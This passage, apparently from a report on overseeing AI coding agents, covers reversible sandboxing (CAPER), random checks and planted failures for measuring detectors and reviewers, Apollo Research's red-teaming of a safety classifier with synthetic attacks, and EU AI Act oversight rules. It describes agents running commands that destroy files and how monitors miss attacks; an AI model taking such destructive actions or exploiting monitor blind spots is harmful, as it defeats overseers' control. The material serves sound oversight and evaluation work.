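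Making an action reversible can be better than reviewing it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built CAPER, which runs each shell command in a sandbox, gives a separate model a report of what the command did, and undoes the changes if that model objects. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command starts a tool that destroys files. With CAPER, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35% for each of six existing systems. CAPER blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The six included auto mode, but with a substitute model as its classifier, so the test doesn't show how the real product would perform.

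CAPER can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. It cuts off outside network access because no one can recall data once it has been sent. Actions with outside effects most need a person's approval beforehand.

### Checking for misses and testing reviewers

Reviewers can check some unflagged cases at random and still catch almost as many failures. With detector B, using 10 of the 300 daily reviews for these checks would give up about one caught failure every eight days, because few of the last cases reviewed under B are failures.

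However, the estimate of misses improves slowly. After 100 days, reviewers would have checked 1,000 unflagged cases and found about 3 failures. That result would be compatible with 6 to 85 misses a day, which means a catch rate between about 45% and 92%.

Checking more of the cases just below the threshold can help. Of the 66 failures that A lets through, about 46 are among the next 770 cases in its ranking, so a check there finds a failure about one time in 17, compared with one in 148 for unflagged cases overall. To estimate the total number of missed failures, the operator must weight each result to account for how heavily its group was sampled. Some checks should still go to the least suspicious cases, since a detector may give low scores to the kinds of failure it can't recognize.

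It also helps to draw a random sample of cases before applying the threshold. This sample contains flagged and unflagged cases in their natural proportions, so it can be used to estimate the base rate and to supply recent sound cases for resetting the threshold. Unflagged cases alone aren't enough for resetting the threshold, because they exclude the sound cases with the highest scores.

Random checks depend on the reviewers' own accuracy, which the operator can measure with planted failures. If reviewers catch 36 of 40 planted failures, their catch rate is probably between 76% and 97%. Planted failures must be harmless if someone approves them, as in Anthropic's study of testers.

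A failure that the operator plants directly in the review queue tests only the reviewer, while one planted in the AI's work also tests the detector. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode the second way, by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary use.

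### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is used for, so a coding agent isn't automatically included. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the requirement.

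The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Article 14 sets no catch rate, false-alarm rate or limit on reviewers' workload, and it doesn't require a person to approve every action. An operator could therefore use any of the four threshold rules, but would find it hard to call oversight effective if reviewers approved most planted failures.

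According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the requirement won't take effect until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the original dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

### What to report for a review queue

Gao proposes that researchers make several choices before testing a monitor, including what it predicts, what information it receives, when it produces a score, what counts as one case and how they will set the threshold. An evaluation for a review queue should state these choices and report results at a threshold the operator could use. The table gives such results for A and B at a false-alarm rate of 2%, assuming reviewers recognise 90% of failures.

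| Figure | How to obtain it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Random sample of all cases | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate | Labelled failures and random checks | 30% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | Recent sound cases | 2% | 2% |
| Cases for reviewers per day | Queue records | 228 | 268 |
| Precision | Checked review decisions | 13% | 26% |
| Utilisation | Queue records | 76% | 89% |
| Mean time in the system | Queue records | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |
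| Reviewer catch rate | Planted failures | 90% | 90% |
| Failures not stopped per day | Random checks and planted failures | 73 | 37 |

The evaluation should report each rate with a margin of error and the number of independent cases used to estimate it. It should also report the catch rate for serious failures separately, the share of actions that never get a score, how often reviewers stop sound actions, and when the threshold was last checked against new data. If the number of reviewers hasn't been decided, the table should cover several workloads, because the better detector may depend on the workload.
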